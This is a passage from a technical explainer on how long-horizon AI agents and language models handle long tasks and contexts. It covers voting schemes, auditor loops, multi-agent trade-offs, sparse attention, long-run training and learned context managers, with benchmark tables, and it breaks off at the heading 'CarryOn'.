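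For the full run, Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't reason before it answers, with *k* = 3. A lead of three gives a 95% chance of success only if the model gets fewer than about 0.4% of moves wrong. GPT-4.1 mini's error rate in short replies was around 0.1%. The system made every move correctly. Reasoning models that charge more per call would have raised the total cost even if they had never made a mistake, because the run needs over a million calls in any case.

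MAKER also discards any reply that exceeds 750 tokens or has the wrong format, then requests another. Roughly one in ten replies longer than about 700 tokens was wrong. In one such reply, the model treated a disk in the middle of a stack as free to move, found three legal moves although the instructions said there would be one, and repeated its reasoning until it ran out of tokens. The researchers had first tried to repair badly formatted replies. Discarding them instead reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong, which matters more to a voting system than a small change in the average error rate.

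Even so, one move took 18 votes. In the wrong replies the researchers reproduce, the model read a list of disks from the wrong end and mistook the bottom disk on a peg for the top one. It then made the same illegal move each time but wrote down the new position in two different ways. MAKER counted these as separate answers, which made it easier for the right answer to pull ahead.

### What the puzzle supplied for free

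Meyerson and colleagues gave MAKER a complete strategy for the puzzle, so it never had to work out what to do next. They acknowledge that the strategy is explicit enough for a short program to carry out. They chose the puzzle to test whether a model can follow clear instructions a million times, and left testing whether it can devise them to later work.

The puzzle's state is also compact, since the positions of the 20 disks and the previous move are enough to choose the next one. An agent halfway through a software project has no comparably short summary to work from, because a decision from the first hour may matter in the tenth.

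Checking was easy too. Each move had only one right answer under the strategy, so a program could compare votes character by character, and the researchers could measure the error rate in advance. Errors were also close to independent. In two trial runs on the same 10,000 moves, the model never got the same move wrong twice.

Most tasks lack this independence. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) had GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Llama models judge the outcomes of prediction market questions. Each was right about 82% of the time. If their errors were independent, a majority vote would be right about 91% of the time, but the actual gain was smaller because the models tended to fail on the same questions. Llama was wrong on 77% of the questions that DeepSeek got wrong. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and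 LLM-as-Judge* (2026) attributes such agreement to shared training data, similar prompts and the agents' influence on each other.

Correlated errors are especially dangerous in a long chain. If the most common reply to even one step is wrong, a larger *k* only makes that reply more likely to win, and the run fails. The formula doesn't account for this because it uses the same *p* for every step.

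Meyerson and colleagues mention tax returns and social benefits as work that needs long sequences of exact steps. Parts of this work resemble the puzzle, such as copying an amount from a form into the right field or checking an income against a fixed limit, and so does extracting the date from each of 10,000 exam notices. Deciding what to do when two documents contradict each other resembles it much less. Programming is somewhere in between, because two correct programs rarely match character by character, but tests can sometimes replace votes.

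In a follow-up, the researchers had GPT-4.1 mini work out how to split the task as well. Some agents proposed ways to split a multiplication into two simpler problems, and others voted on the proposals and the answers. With enough votes, the system solved every five-digit multiplication and 95% of six-digit ones. This is a step toward handling tasks that come without a strategy, although multiplication has exact answers and well-known ways to break it up.

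### An auditor between the steps

For tasks with no known strategy, a scaffold can choose each part only after checking the previous one. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *LongHorizon-Harness*, divide the job among three roles that take turns:

1. A manager keeps a record of requirements, files and facts, and marks each as completed, pending, blocked or untrusted. It has no access to the computer. It chooses the next subtask and writes down how to tell when it is done.
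2. An executor carries out the subtask in a fresh context. When it finishes, the scaffold discards its history and keeps only its report.
3. An auditor, also with a fresh context, inspects the computer with read-only tools and records what has actually changed.

The manager updates its record from the audit, not the executor's claims. The loop can run for up to 25 rounds. Each round works like a context reset with an independently checked handoff.

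The main tests used the model Qwen 3.7-Plus in all three roles. WeaveBench requires agents to combine desktop programs with a command line. OSWorld 2.0 consists of desktop tasks that take people a median of 1.6 hours.

| Test | Baseline | With the loop | Tokens compared with baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeaveBench | 51.8% | 80.7% | 2.3 times |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 69.7% | 77.2% | 24% fewer |
| OSWorld 2.0 | 2.8% | 8.3% | 3.6 times (output only) |

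The WeaveBench and Terminal-Bench results are more convincing because the loop and the baseline used the same model, and Claude Code did the work for both. On OSWorld, the baseline could only operate the screen, while the loop could also run commands, so some of the gain may come from better tools. The same problem affects a test with Claude Opus 4.7, which completed 12 of 34 OSWorld tasks with the loop and 7 without it. The loop also failed three tasks that the baseline had completed, scoring zero on two of them.

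In one pair of runs, the loop helped with a problem common in long histories. A dialog box in the network tool Wireshark had stopped responding. Without the loop, Claude Code noticed this but kept returning to the box for more than 400 steps. With the loop, the manager recorded which evidence was still missing, and later executors collected it, which raised the score from 0.59 to 0.92.

Ma and colleagues did not remove the manager, the fresh contexts or the auditor one at a time, so we can't tell from their results which matters most. They also did not test whether the baseline would do better on WeaveBench with extra tokens, for instance to make a second attempt. On Terminal-Bench, the loop used fewer tokens and still did better than the baseline, so extra computation can't explain that gain.

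The loop helped most where the auditor could check something definite. On system-administration tasks in Terminal-Bench, where the auditor could check whether a program was installed and running, success rose from 59% to 89%. Success fell from 79% to 67% on data-science tasks and from 92% to 75% on mathematics tasks, though these categories contain only a few tasks each. Some tasks have hidden thresholds, and an auditor that misinterprets the requirement will approve a wrong answer.

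On 17 WeaveBench games, the loop raised Qwen's average score from 0.52 to 0.73 but tripled its token use. It raised the score of Opus 4.7, a stronger model, from 0.68 to 0.81 and cut its token use by a third. Ma and colleagues suggest that the difference in token use arose because Opus needed fewer rounds of repair. Shorter contexts may also have saved tokens at every step.

### The dispute over teams of agents

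Two AI companies published apparently opposite advice in June 2025. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a lead agent that plans a search and assigns parts of it to subagents working in parallel. With Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 as the subagents, the system outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on an internal test. One task was to find the board members of every information-technology company in the S&P 500. The multi-agent system divided the companies among its subagents, while the single agent searched one after another and failed.

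Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, argued against such teams. *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (jxnl.co, 2025) describes a session in which its co-founder Walden Yan discussed building a copy of the game *Flappy Bird*. If one agent makes the background and another makes the bird, information gets lost on the way to each agent, as in a game of telephone. Floyd's *Your Multi-Agent System Is an Org Chart* points out that giving both agents the full task doesn't solve the problem. The task leaves many choices open, and agents that can't see each other's work may make a bird and a background in clashing styles.

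The examples differ in how much the parts depend on each other. A subagent can look up one company's board without knowing what other subagents have found. The parts of a game have to work together, and much of what makes them fit is never written down. Anthropic warns in its post that most coding tasks have fewer parts that agents can work on independently than research does.

Anthropic's figure also doesn't show how much of the gain came from dividing the work and how much from using more tokens. Its multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens as a chat, compared with about four times for single agents. On BrowseComp, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Early versions also wasted tokens, sometimes starting 50 subagents for a simple question.

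*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) removed this advantage by giving single agents and teams the same amount of computation. It tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. On financial analysis, which splits easily, a team with an orchestrator did 80.8% better than a single agent. On web research, the best team structure did 9.2% better. On a planning game in which each step constrains the next, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse. Teams whose agents worked separately multiplied errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times when an orchestrator checked the results.

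They also found that extra agents tended to hurt once a single agent could solve about 45% of the tasks. This rule is loose, since their statistical model explains only 37% of the variation in scores. LongHorizon-Harness improved on baselines of 52% and 70%, both above that threshold, perhaps because only one of its agents makes changes at a time, so there are no parallel decisions to reconcile.

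nextgenoperator's *When one agent beats your multi-agent system* reports on a later study, from April 2026, in which Dat Tran and Douwe Kiela of Stanford gave a single agent the same amount of computation as a team. The single agent did at least as well. Using equal amounts is a fair way to test efficiency, but it removes one reason for using subagents, which is to apply more computation to a question than is useful within one context.

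Subagents can add little when the single agent is already strong. With Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic found that subagents improved results on BrowseComp by only 2.8% over the best single-agent runs. Opus 4.6 already did well on BrowseComp with compaction, which left less for subagents to add. The 2.8% isn't directly comparable with the 90.2% from 2025, because both the test and the model changed.

Cognition (2026) has since changed its position and now uses several agents in Devin for a few specific purposes. According to ZenML (2026), only one agent writes code at a time while others review it or give advice, and a manager coordinates child agents on larger jobs. The reviewing agents find an average of two bugs per proposed change, 58% of them severe. These figures don't show how many of those bugs the writing agent would have found by checking its own work with the same number of tokens.

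## Extending what the base model can do with long contexts

Summaries, searchable logs and subagents keep each model call short. Developers can instead change the model so that it accepts longer inputs, processes them more efficiently or keeps working through longer tasks. They could even update its weights during use, so that it retains information from text that is no longer in its context.

### Positions and longer training texts

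A transformer needs information about the order of its tokens, and many models get it from rotary position embedding, or RoPE. Attention compares a vector for the current token with a vector for each earlier one. RoPE splits each vector into pairs of numbers and rotates every pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. If a pair turns by *θ* per token, the angle between the tokens at positions *i* and *j* is

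*θ* × (*i* − *j*)

so the comparison depends on how far apart the two tokens are.

Models have trouble with distances between tokens that never came up in training. For example, a slow pair might turn by 1/10,000 of a radian per token. In training texts of 4,000 tokens, it turns by at most 0.4 radians, or 23 degrees. Over a million tokens, it makes almost 16 full turns, so the model encounters angles it was not trained on. Developers can slow every rotation by a factor of 250, so that a million tokens cover the same range of angles as 4,000 did in training, but this makes neighboring tokens harder to tell apart. Better methods slow some pairs more than others. With either approach, the model usually needs more training on longer texts.

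*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes such training for two open-weight models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, both with a million-token window. V4-Pro uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters for each token, and V4-Flash uses 13 billion of its 284 billion. DeepSeek trained them on sequences of 4,000 tokens, then 16,000, 64,000 and finally a million. Meta, by contrast, trained Llama 4 Scout on only a fortieth of the length it advertised. DeepSeek also applies RoPE to only 64 of the 512 numbers in each vector, so most of the comparison between vectors doesn't depend on position.

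A long training sequence doesn't always teach a model to connect distant passages. DeepSeek packs several documents into one sequence and blocks attention between them, so a million-token sequence made of 50 reports of 20,000 tokens each gives the model no practice connecting passages more than 20,000 tokens apart. This is presumably why DeepSeek made a special effort to collect long documents, such as scientific papers and technical reports.

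A longer context window prevents overflow up to the new limit, and training on longer texts can reduce long-context degradation. Neither helps with lost state, because the model still starts each session with only its input. The output limit can also remain much lower than the input limit. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* page lists a window of a million tokens but a maximum output of 128,000, so a job whose result is as long as its input may still not fit in one reply.

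### What full attention costs

In full attention, the model compares each token with every earlier one, so each attention head makes about *N*²/2 comparisons for a text of *N* tokens. That is 50 million comparisons for 10,000 tokens and 500 billion for a million tokens, or 10,000 times as many for a text 100 times as long. The rest of the model's computation grows only in proportion to *N*, so attention accounts for most of the computation on very long inputs.

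Long contexts also take a lot of memory, because the model stores vectors for all earlier tokens in a key-value (KV) cache to avoid recomputing them at every step. In one common design, each layer keeps eight pairs of vectors per token, with 128 two-byte numbers in each vector. A 61-layer model like V4-Pro would then need about 250 gigabytes for a million tokens. DeepSeek estimates that its models need about 2% as much memory as this design, which comes to roughly 5 gigabytes for V4-Pro.

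### How DeepSeek-V4 reads less of the text

*DeepSeek-V4* combines two kinds of attention layer, which mostly alternate. The first kind, compressed sparse attention, works in three steps:

1. It merges the stored vectors of every four tokens into one entry.
2. A small search component, the indexer, scores every entry for its relevance to the current token.
3. The layer reads only the entries with the highest scores (1,024 in V4-Pro and 512 in V4-Flash), plus the last 128 tokens in uncompressed form.

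The other kind, heavily compressed attention, merges every 128 tokens into one entry and reads all the entries, again with the last 128 tokens uncompressed. The table shows what each kind of layer in V4-Pro processes to produce one new token at the end of a million-token text.

| Type of attention | Entries the indexer scores | Entries the layer reads |
|---|---|---|
| Full attention, for comparison | None | 1,000,000 |
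| Compressed sparse attention | 250,000 | 1,152 |
| Heavily compressed attention | None | About 7,940 |

At this length, V4-Pro needs 27% of the computation per token and 10% of the cache that its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.2, would need. V4-Flash needs 10% of the computation and 7% of the cache. The reductions would be larger relative to full attention, since V3.2 already used sparse attention.

The amount of computation still grows with *N*², though with a much smaller constant factor. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026), which tests V4-Flash, points out that the indexer scans the full context for every new token. Over a whole text, that adds up to *N*²/8 scores. Each score takes about a sixteenth of the multiplications needed to read an entry. But at a million tokens, a sparse layer in V4-Pro still uses about 13 times as many multiplications to choose entries as to read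 them, although it chooses them at lower precision.

Linear attention gets rid of the square altogether. Each layer keeps a table *S* of fixed size and updates it once per token:

*Sₜ* = *Sₜ₋₁* + *vₜkₜ*ᵀ

Here *kₜ* and *vₜ* are two vectors computed from the current token, and when the model processes later tokens, it reads from the table instead of from the text. The computation per token stays constant as the text grows, but the table's capacity is fixed too. To repeat any one of a million arbitrary tokens from a vocabulary of 128,000, the model would need to store about 17 bits for each, or 17 million bits in total, and a text twice as long would need twice as many. Real text is more predictable, but a fixed-size table still has to lose details once the text is long enough. Developers therefore often build hybrids, which use linear attention in most layers and keep direct access to earlier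 tokens in a few.

### What sparse attention does to reliability

Attention methods that use less compute mainly help with overflow, by making a long window practical. They could also reduce the dilution that comes with long inputs. A token that scores 10 points above all the others gets only 2% of the attention weight among a million tokens, but it would get 95% among the 1,152 entries that a sparse layer attends to.

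That only works if the indexer selects the right entry. If the relevant entry ranks 1,025th, the layer can't use it for this token, although other layers and later tokens may still use it.

Sparse attention seems less suited to linear tasks, where the relevant material grows with the input. The 1,024 chosen entries represent about 4,000 tokens, or 0.4% of a million-token input. An agent counting the exams mentioned in 5,000 emails can't cover them all with one selection of entries. The heavily compressed layers cover the whole input, but each entry blends 128 tokens, which may be an entire email. The model would have to build up the count across many tokens and layers, or write it out in its reasoning.

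Reasoning makes a large difference with a million tokens of context. DeepSeek ran its models on two tests at this length. In OpenAI's MRCR, the model has to return the right one of several similar passages. CorpusQA asks questions about a large collection of documents, and DeepSeek considers it closer to real use. The table gives scores out of 100 at three levels of reasoning effort.

| Model and test | No reasoning | High effort | Maximum effort |
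|---|---|---|---|
| V4-Pro, MRCR | 44.7 | 83.3 | 83.5 |
| V4-Flash, MRCR | 37.5 | 76.9 | 78.7 |
| V4-Pro, CorpusQA | 35.6 | 56.5 | 62.0 |
| V4-Flash, CorpusQA | 15.5 | 59.3 | 60.5 |

Reasoning adds 26 to 45 points with the same architecture and context window. It matters much more than model size, since V4-Flash at maximum effort is within five points of V4-Pro on both tests. The lack of reasoning may therefore explain part of V4-Flash's steep decline on Willette and colleagues' long lists.

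Even with these changes, both models still perform worse at very long contexts. Their MRCR scores hold steady up to 128,000 tokens and then visibly decline, although DeepSeek trained the models on sequences of up to a million tokens.

### Training on long agent runs

Reading long texts is only part of an agent's job, so some researchers train models on long runs of actual work. In *KLong*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a 106-billion-parameter model for PaperBench, a test in which an agent reproduces 20 machine-learning papers by writing the code and running the experiments. A judge model grades the code against a detailed list of criteria from the papers' authors.

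The model first learned general skills, such as coding and search, from examples. For the main training, a search agent collected papers from three large conferences, and another agent wrote grading criteria for each paper. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then tried to reproduce the papers, and the researchers kept thousands of its better runs as demonstrations.

These runs were too long for the model's window, so Liu and colleagues cut them into overlapping pieces and began every piece with the task description and the part where the agent reads the paper. For example, if a run has 700 steps, the window has room for 100 of them, and neighboring pieces share 20, the run becomes nine pieces, which start at steps 1, 81, 161 and so on. The model learns to choose the action at step 650 from the paper and the recent steps, without the middle of the history.

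The last stage was reinforcement learning. The model attempted each paper several times, and the judge scored the code from each attempt. Training then made the actions from above-average attempts more likely and those from below-average ones less likely. If four attempts score 40, 50, 55 and 75, the average is 55, so the attempt that scored 75 counts as +20 and the one that scored 40 counts as −15. A full attempt can take more than 12 hours, which is too long for this kind of training, so the researchers stopped attempts after two hours at first, then four, and finally six.

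| Training so far | PaperBench score |
|---|---|
| General skills only | 38.6 |
| Plus demonstrations in pieces | 55.9 |
| Plus reinforcement learning, up to 2 hours | 57.3 |
| Plus reinforcement learning, up to 4 hours | 58.7 |
| Plus reinforcement learning, up to 6 hours | 62.6 |

The finished model, KLong, beat Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model almost ten times its size, by 11 points. It also outscored GPT-5 (52.3), but not Claude Sonnet 4.5 (69.8), the model it had learned from.

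Almost three quarters of the improvement came from the demonstrations. They also lengthened the agent's average run from 115 turns and 1.5 hours to 733 turns and 8.9 hours, so much of the gain may come from not stopping early. The demonstrations also taught the model how to reproduce papers, which the earlier training hadn't covered. Training a second copy of the model on only the first piece of each run could separate the two effects.

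The six-hour stage gave the clearest gain from reinforcement learning. The two earlier stages added less than 1.5 points each, which could easily be due to chance with only 20 papers. Liu and colleagues also tested the model on other kinds of work before and after reinforcement learning.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 304 of 500 | 314 of 500 |
| Terminal-Bench Hard (command-line tasks) | 7 of 48 | 8 of 48 |
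| SEC-bench (security tasks) | 15 of 300 | 23 of 300 |
| MLE-bench (beat the median in machine-learning competitions) | 5 of 22 | 6 of 22 |

All four results improved, and Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that the skill generalizes, but each difference is small enough to be due to chance. Reinforcement learning on reproducing papers made the model better at that task and may have helped a little with others.

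This kind of training addresses degradation in agents, such as stopping too soon or losing track of the task once old steps are gone. It can't prevent overflow. If each turn adds 2,000 tokens, a run of 733 turns produces almost 1.5 million, so the scaffold still has to remove part of the history. The training also doesn't help with lost state, because the model learns how to do a type of task but remembers nothing about the job it did last week. The researchers also improved PaperBench's standard scaffold, for example by forcing the agent to read the paper and by blocking the finish command early in a run.

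Training on long runs can also bias a model toward short answers if the training system restarts interrupted attempts from scratch. DeepSeek's system may interrupt an attempt at any time to free up processors. If it interrupted 10% of attempts each hour and restarted them, a one-hour attempt would have a 90% chance of finishing undisturbed, while a ten-hour attempt would have a 35% chance. Short attempts would then be overrepresented in the training data. DeepSeek avoids this by saving every token as the model writes it, so that an interrupted attempt can continue where it stopped.

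### Storing new information in the weights

All the models so far keep the same weights during use. In test-time training, the model instead adjusts some of its weights as it reads, using the same kind of step as in ordinary training:

*W* ← *W* − *η* ∇*L*(*W*)

*L* measures how badly the model with weights *W* predicts the passage it has just read, and *η* sets the size of the step. After the update, the weights store part of the passage, so it can be removed from the context. Linear attention does something similar on a small scale, since its table *S* acts like a set of weights that changes with every token.

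If the model discards these changes at the end of a session, they can help only with overflow. Continual learning keeps them, which makes it the only model-level method that could fix lost state. For example, an agent that filled in the exam spreadsheet on Monday could still know on Thursday why it had left out one course, even if the scaffold had saved nothing.

Updating the model's weights on an email makes the email's wording more likely, but the model may still get exact details wrong later, such as the booking reference RB-70418. Larger or repeated updates would help it recall the reference, but they could damage its other knowledge.

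Each user would also need separate weights. At four bits per parameter, a full copy of V4-Pro takes 800 gigabytes, compared with about 5 gigabytes for the cache of a million-token context. A practical system would have to change only a small part of the model. Changing one parameter in a thousand would reduce storage to 0.8 gigabytes per user.

Mistakes would also be harder to correct. A developer can open a memory file and fix a wrong exam date, but a wrong date in the weights isn't stored in any single place where someone could find it, and it would affect every later session.

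*DeepSeek-V4* mentions online learning, in which a model keeps learning during use, only as something that efficient long contexts may eventually help make possible.

### How much successive models have improved

Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* page still lists a context window of a million tokens for Anthropic's newest model, but models have become better at using that space.

Two Claude models from 2026 show this on GraphWalks, the test with links between nodes. The scores again come from Agentpedia. The last column shows how much of the gap between the older model's score and 100 the newer model closed.

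| Task and length | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Mythos 5 | Shortfall eliminated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct links, 1 million tokens | 83.3 | 97.5 | 85% |
| Following links outward, 1 million tokens | 68.1 | 79.4 | 35% |
| Following links outward, 256,000 tokens | 85.9 | 91.1 | 37% |

Mythos 5 is better at both tasks, but it closed most of the gap on the simpler one, finding direct links, and only about a third of the gap on the one that requires many connected steps.

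GPT-6 Astra already scores close to perfect on MRCR, which leaves less room to measure further progress. Progress on aggregation, such as the counting in OOLONG, has been less steady, since GPT-5.2 did worse there than the older GPT-5.

DeepSeek's report allows a more direct check of whether retrieval scores predict anything else. DeepSeek ran its competitors' models itself on the two long-context tests to keep the settings consistent. It left out GPT-5.4 because OpenAI's API failed to respond to many queries. The agent scores may come from different scaffolds.

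| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRCR, 1 million tokens | 92.9 | 83.5 | 76.3 |
| CorpusQA, 1 million tokens | 71.7 | 62.0 | 53.8 |
| BrowseComp (web research) | 83.7 | 83.4 | 85.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 80.8 | 80.6 | 80.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 65.4 | 67.9 | 68.5 |

The three models rank in the same order on MRCR as on CorpusQA, with gaps of about the same size. Among these models, better retrieval went along with better answers about document collections, but not with better agent work. Opus 4.6 leads Gemini 3.1 Pro by almost 17 points on MRCR, yet the two score nearly the same on the software bug test, and Gemini is slightly ahead on the other two agent tests. This may partly be because many agent runs are much shorter than a million tokens, so they don't test the full window.

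V4-Flash and V4-Pro make a cleaner comparison because they share an architecture and DeepSeek tested both in its own scaffold. At high reasoning effort, V4-Flash scored 59.3 on CorpusQA and V4-Pro scored 56.5. On BrowseComp, V4-Flash scored 53.5 and V4-Pro scored 80.4. V4-Flash, the smaller model, answered questions about a million tokens of documents just as well but was far worse at finding information on the web. Choosing searches and deciding what to look for next evidently depend on abilities other than those needed to answer questions about long documents.

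DeepSeek also used less than the full million-token window for agents. It limited the context to 512,000 tokens in its coding and search tests, and on BrowseComp the scaffold discarded old history. The model got its best published search result with help from context management.

Anthropic has moved toward measuring long context through agent work. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the long-context section contains a single test, ProgramBench. The agent gets a finished program and its documentation but not the source code, and has to write a new program that behaves the same way. The originals range from small command-line tools to the database SQLite. After removing 34 tasks with unreliable tests, Anthropic scored the models on the other 166:

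| Model | Hidden tests passed |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 86.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.6% |

Anthropic calls ProgramBench a strong measure of long-context coding because some runs fill the whole million-token window. It is closer to real use than tests of finding a passage planted in a long text. But the average combines short runs with very long ones, and the larger programs are also harder to write, so we can't tell from the scores how much reliability falls with length.

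The three models also score too close together to show much progress. The difference is larger on FrontierSWE v2, a set of engineering and research tasks on which the strongest models often work for close to 20 hours. Fable 5.1 scored 0.57 out of 1 there, and Fable 5 scored 0.48. Both models have a million-token window, so the gain didn't come from a larger window.

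## Training models to manage their own context

Most scaffolds shorten an agent's history with fixed rules or with summaries from a model not specially trained for the job. Developers can also train a model to do this well. GrepMem and the fine-tuned recursive language model were small examples, each training a model to use one particular scaffold. Larger projects have tried three designs. Some train the acting model to shorten its own history. Others leave the acting model unchanged and train a smaller model to edit or select the acting model's context. A third approach changes no weights and has a model rewrite the scaffold's rules after analyzing past runs.

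### Folding finished subtasks away

*Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives an agent two extra tools. One opens a branch for a subtask, and the other closes it with a short message. The scaffold then removes everything in the branch except the message from the context. In the exam task, the agent could open a branch to find the biology exam, read thirty emails there, and return one line with the date and room.

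A branch is like a subagent, except that it starts with the whole main thread in its context instead of only a written brief. For example, if the agent has already read that project courses have no exam, the branch has that information too.

Sun and colleagues trained Seed-OSS-36B, an open-weight model from ByteDance, with reinforcement learning. The model attempts each task eight times, and an attempt earns a reward *R* of 1 for success and 0 for failure. With this reward alone, the agent did too much reading in the main thread and often kept working in a branch after finishing its subtask. The researchers therefore added penalties *Q* for particular tokens:

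- −1 for tokens in the main thread once it fills more than half the window, except in turns that open a branch
- −0.2 for tokens in a branch that strayed from its subtask, as judged by GPT-5-nano
- −1 for tokens in a failed tool call

Training then makes each token more or less likely according to its advantage:

advantage = (clip(*R* + *Q*, 0, 1) − mean of *R*) / standard deviation of *R*

The clip keeps *R* + *Q* between 0 and 1. If half the attempts succeed, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5. A token in a successful attempt then gets +1 with no penalty, +0.6 in a branch that strayed, and −1 with a full penalty. In a failed attempt, every token gets −1 with or without a penalty, because *R* + *Q* can't go below 0. So the penalties affect only successful attempts, where they discourage wasteful steps.

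The table shows the percentage of tasks solved before and after training.

| Context handling | Window (tokens) | BrowseComp-Plus | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain loop | 32,000 | 28.6 → 44.6 | 43.6 → 48.0 |
| Plain loop | 327,000 | 47.8 → 54.0 | 55.2 → 57.4 |
| Summaries | 32,000 | 38.6 → 52.7 | 48.8 → 55.0 |
| Folding, no penalties | 32,000 | 42.0 → 56.7 | 49.2 → 56.4 |
| Folding, with penalties | 32,000 | 42.0 → 62.0 | 49.2 → 58.0 |

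Folding did worse than the plain loop with a large window on both tests before training, but better on both after training. On BrowseComp-Plus, folding scored 5.8 points lower than that loop with the untrained model and 8.0 points higher with the trained ones. The 13.8-point difference suggests a positive interaction between folding and training, but it isn't a clean measurement because each scaffold had its own trained copy of the model. Sun and colleagues did not test the copy trained on folding in the plain loop, which would have shown how much it had learned about folding and how much about searching.

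The folding agent probably learned a good deal about searching from training, because training without penalties raised every method with the small window by 14 to 16 points on BrowseComp-Plus, including the plain loop, which can't fold. The folding agent's main thread also grew from about 12,000 to 22,000 tokens, and it finished fewer of its runs. Adding the penalties cut the main thread to about 8,000 tokens and raised the score by another 5.3 points, which is a better estimate of how much learning to fold well helped.

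The final lead over the large window is only 12 of the test's 150 questions, and three of 500 bugs on SWE-bench Verified. It is safer to conclude that the trained folding agent did about as well with a tenth of the context at any one time. The skill also carried over to longer jobs. When given 50 questions as one task, the agent opened 32.6 branches on average, although it had trained with at most ten.

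When a model is trained to write its own summaries, each training update changes those summaries and therefore the inputs for its later decisions, which doesn't happen in ordinary reinforcement learning. Shao, Miao and colleagues (2025) argue in *FoldAct* that this makes training unstable when the training method treats a summary like any other action. Their method computes separate training signals for summaries and actions, and trains on selected segments of each run, which made training about five times as fast.

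### AdaCoM: a small model that edits another agent's context

Developers usually can't train a closed model such as Claude or GPT. Yi, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Agent-Compatible Context Management for Long-Horizon Tasks*, therefore leave the agent frozen and train a separate manager, the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B. Their system, AdaCoM, repeats four steps:

1. The agent takes an action, and the scaffold adds the action and its result to the context.
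2. The scaffold gives the manager the whole context as a list of numbered messages.
3. The manager returns a list of edits. Each edit names one or more messages, gives a short reason and supplies new text. Empty text deletes the messages, and anything else rewrites or merges them. Messages that no edit names stay as they are.
4. The scaffold applies the edits, removes the reasons and passes the result to the agent.

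In the exam task, the manager might replace messages 6 to 9, which hold four inbox searches, with "Biology: April 3, room 12. Chemistry: not found under 'exam' or 'test'." Recording the failed searches makes the agent less likely to repeat them.

The manager first learns the format from edits written by a larger model. Reinforcement learning then rewards it mainly for whether the frozen agent's final answer is right. Because the final answer is weak evidence about any single edit, Yi and colleagues add smaller rewards and penalties at each step. The manager loses points if the context gets too long, if an edit is malformed, or if the agent makes the same tool call twice in a row, which suggests that an edit removed something useful. On BrowseComp-Plus, it gains points when the agent's next search finds a document known to contain the evidence. This reward requires labeled documents, which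 most real tasks don't have.

The table gives percent accuracy on 150 BrowseComp-Plus questions, averaged over three runs. Each agent had its own separately trained manager. The last column shows the average amount of context left after the trained AdaCoM manager's edits.

| Agent | Plain loop | Untrained manager | Trained to summarize | AdaCoM | Tokens kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17.8 | 17.6 | 25.1 | 26.2 | 1,900 |
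| Kimi-K2 | 18.6 | 28.0 | 33.8 | 36.2 | 3,400 |
| Qwen3-Max | 27.8 | 21.1 | 32.2 | 36.7 | 5,200 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 32.6 | 21.3 | 26.4 | 35.3 | 7,000 |
| Average | 24.2 | 22.0 | 29.4 | 33.6 | |

An untrained manager did slightly worse than no manager, so the training clearly matters. Kimi-K2's score almost doubled, most likely because it repeated fewer tool calls. In the plain loop, 42.6% of its calls repeated earlier ones, and the manager reduced this by recording what the agent had already tried. A simple rule that blocked repeated calls might have achieved some of the same gain, but Yi and colleagues did not test one. GLM-4.5-Air improved by 2.8 points, or about four questions, which could easily be chance.

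AdaCoM's baselines are also low. Sun and colleagues measured 56.6% for GLM-4.5-Air in a plain loop, with the same retriever and a test set of the same size. The two groups used different tools and limits, but the 24-point gap between their plain loops is much larger than AdaCoM's average gain of 9.4 points. AdaCoM may add less to an agent that already has a good setup.

### Fidelity against reliability

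Managers learned to keep more context for agents that did better in the plain loop. The managers for DeepSeek and Kimi compressed the history after nearly every step, while those for Qwen and GLM let raw tool results build up and compressed them occasionally in batches. Yi and colleagues call this a trade-off between fidelity and reliability. Raw history preserves exact details, but adding more of it past an agent's effective context length makes the agent's reasoning less reliable. A stronger agent can use more raw text before the harm outweighs the benefit.

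This result rests on four agents, two of which have almost the same baseline. The measure of strength is also partly circular, because coping well with long histories itself improves an agent's performance in a plain loop. GLM-4.5-Air ranks first, though few would call it the strongest of the four models overall. So the result may reflect tolerance for long contexts more than general ability.

Still, the direction is plausible, and it suggests that context managers should step in later and remove less as models improve. A manager trained for an older agent will tend to compress too much for its successor, as happened when Yi and colleagues gave GLM the managers trained for other agents. Most other swaps worked, and 23 of 28 pairings of an agent with another agent's manager beat the plain loop. Kimi did nearly as well with DeepSeek's manager as with its own. A developer who upgrades to a similar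 model can probably keep the manager, but one who upgrades to a much better model should test whether it still helps.

Yi and colleagues tested few of the newest closed models, partly because they expected a 4-billion-parameter manager to hold back a very strong agent. They suggest calling the manager only when the context nears the agent's effective length. With a strong enough agent, this approach would be ordinary compaction with a well-chosen threshold.

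### CarryOn: a selector that can change its mind

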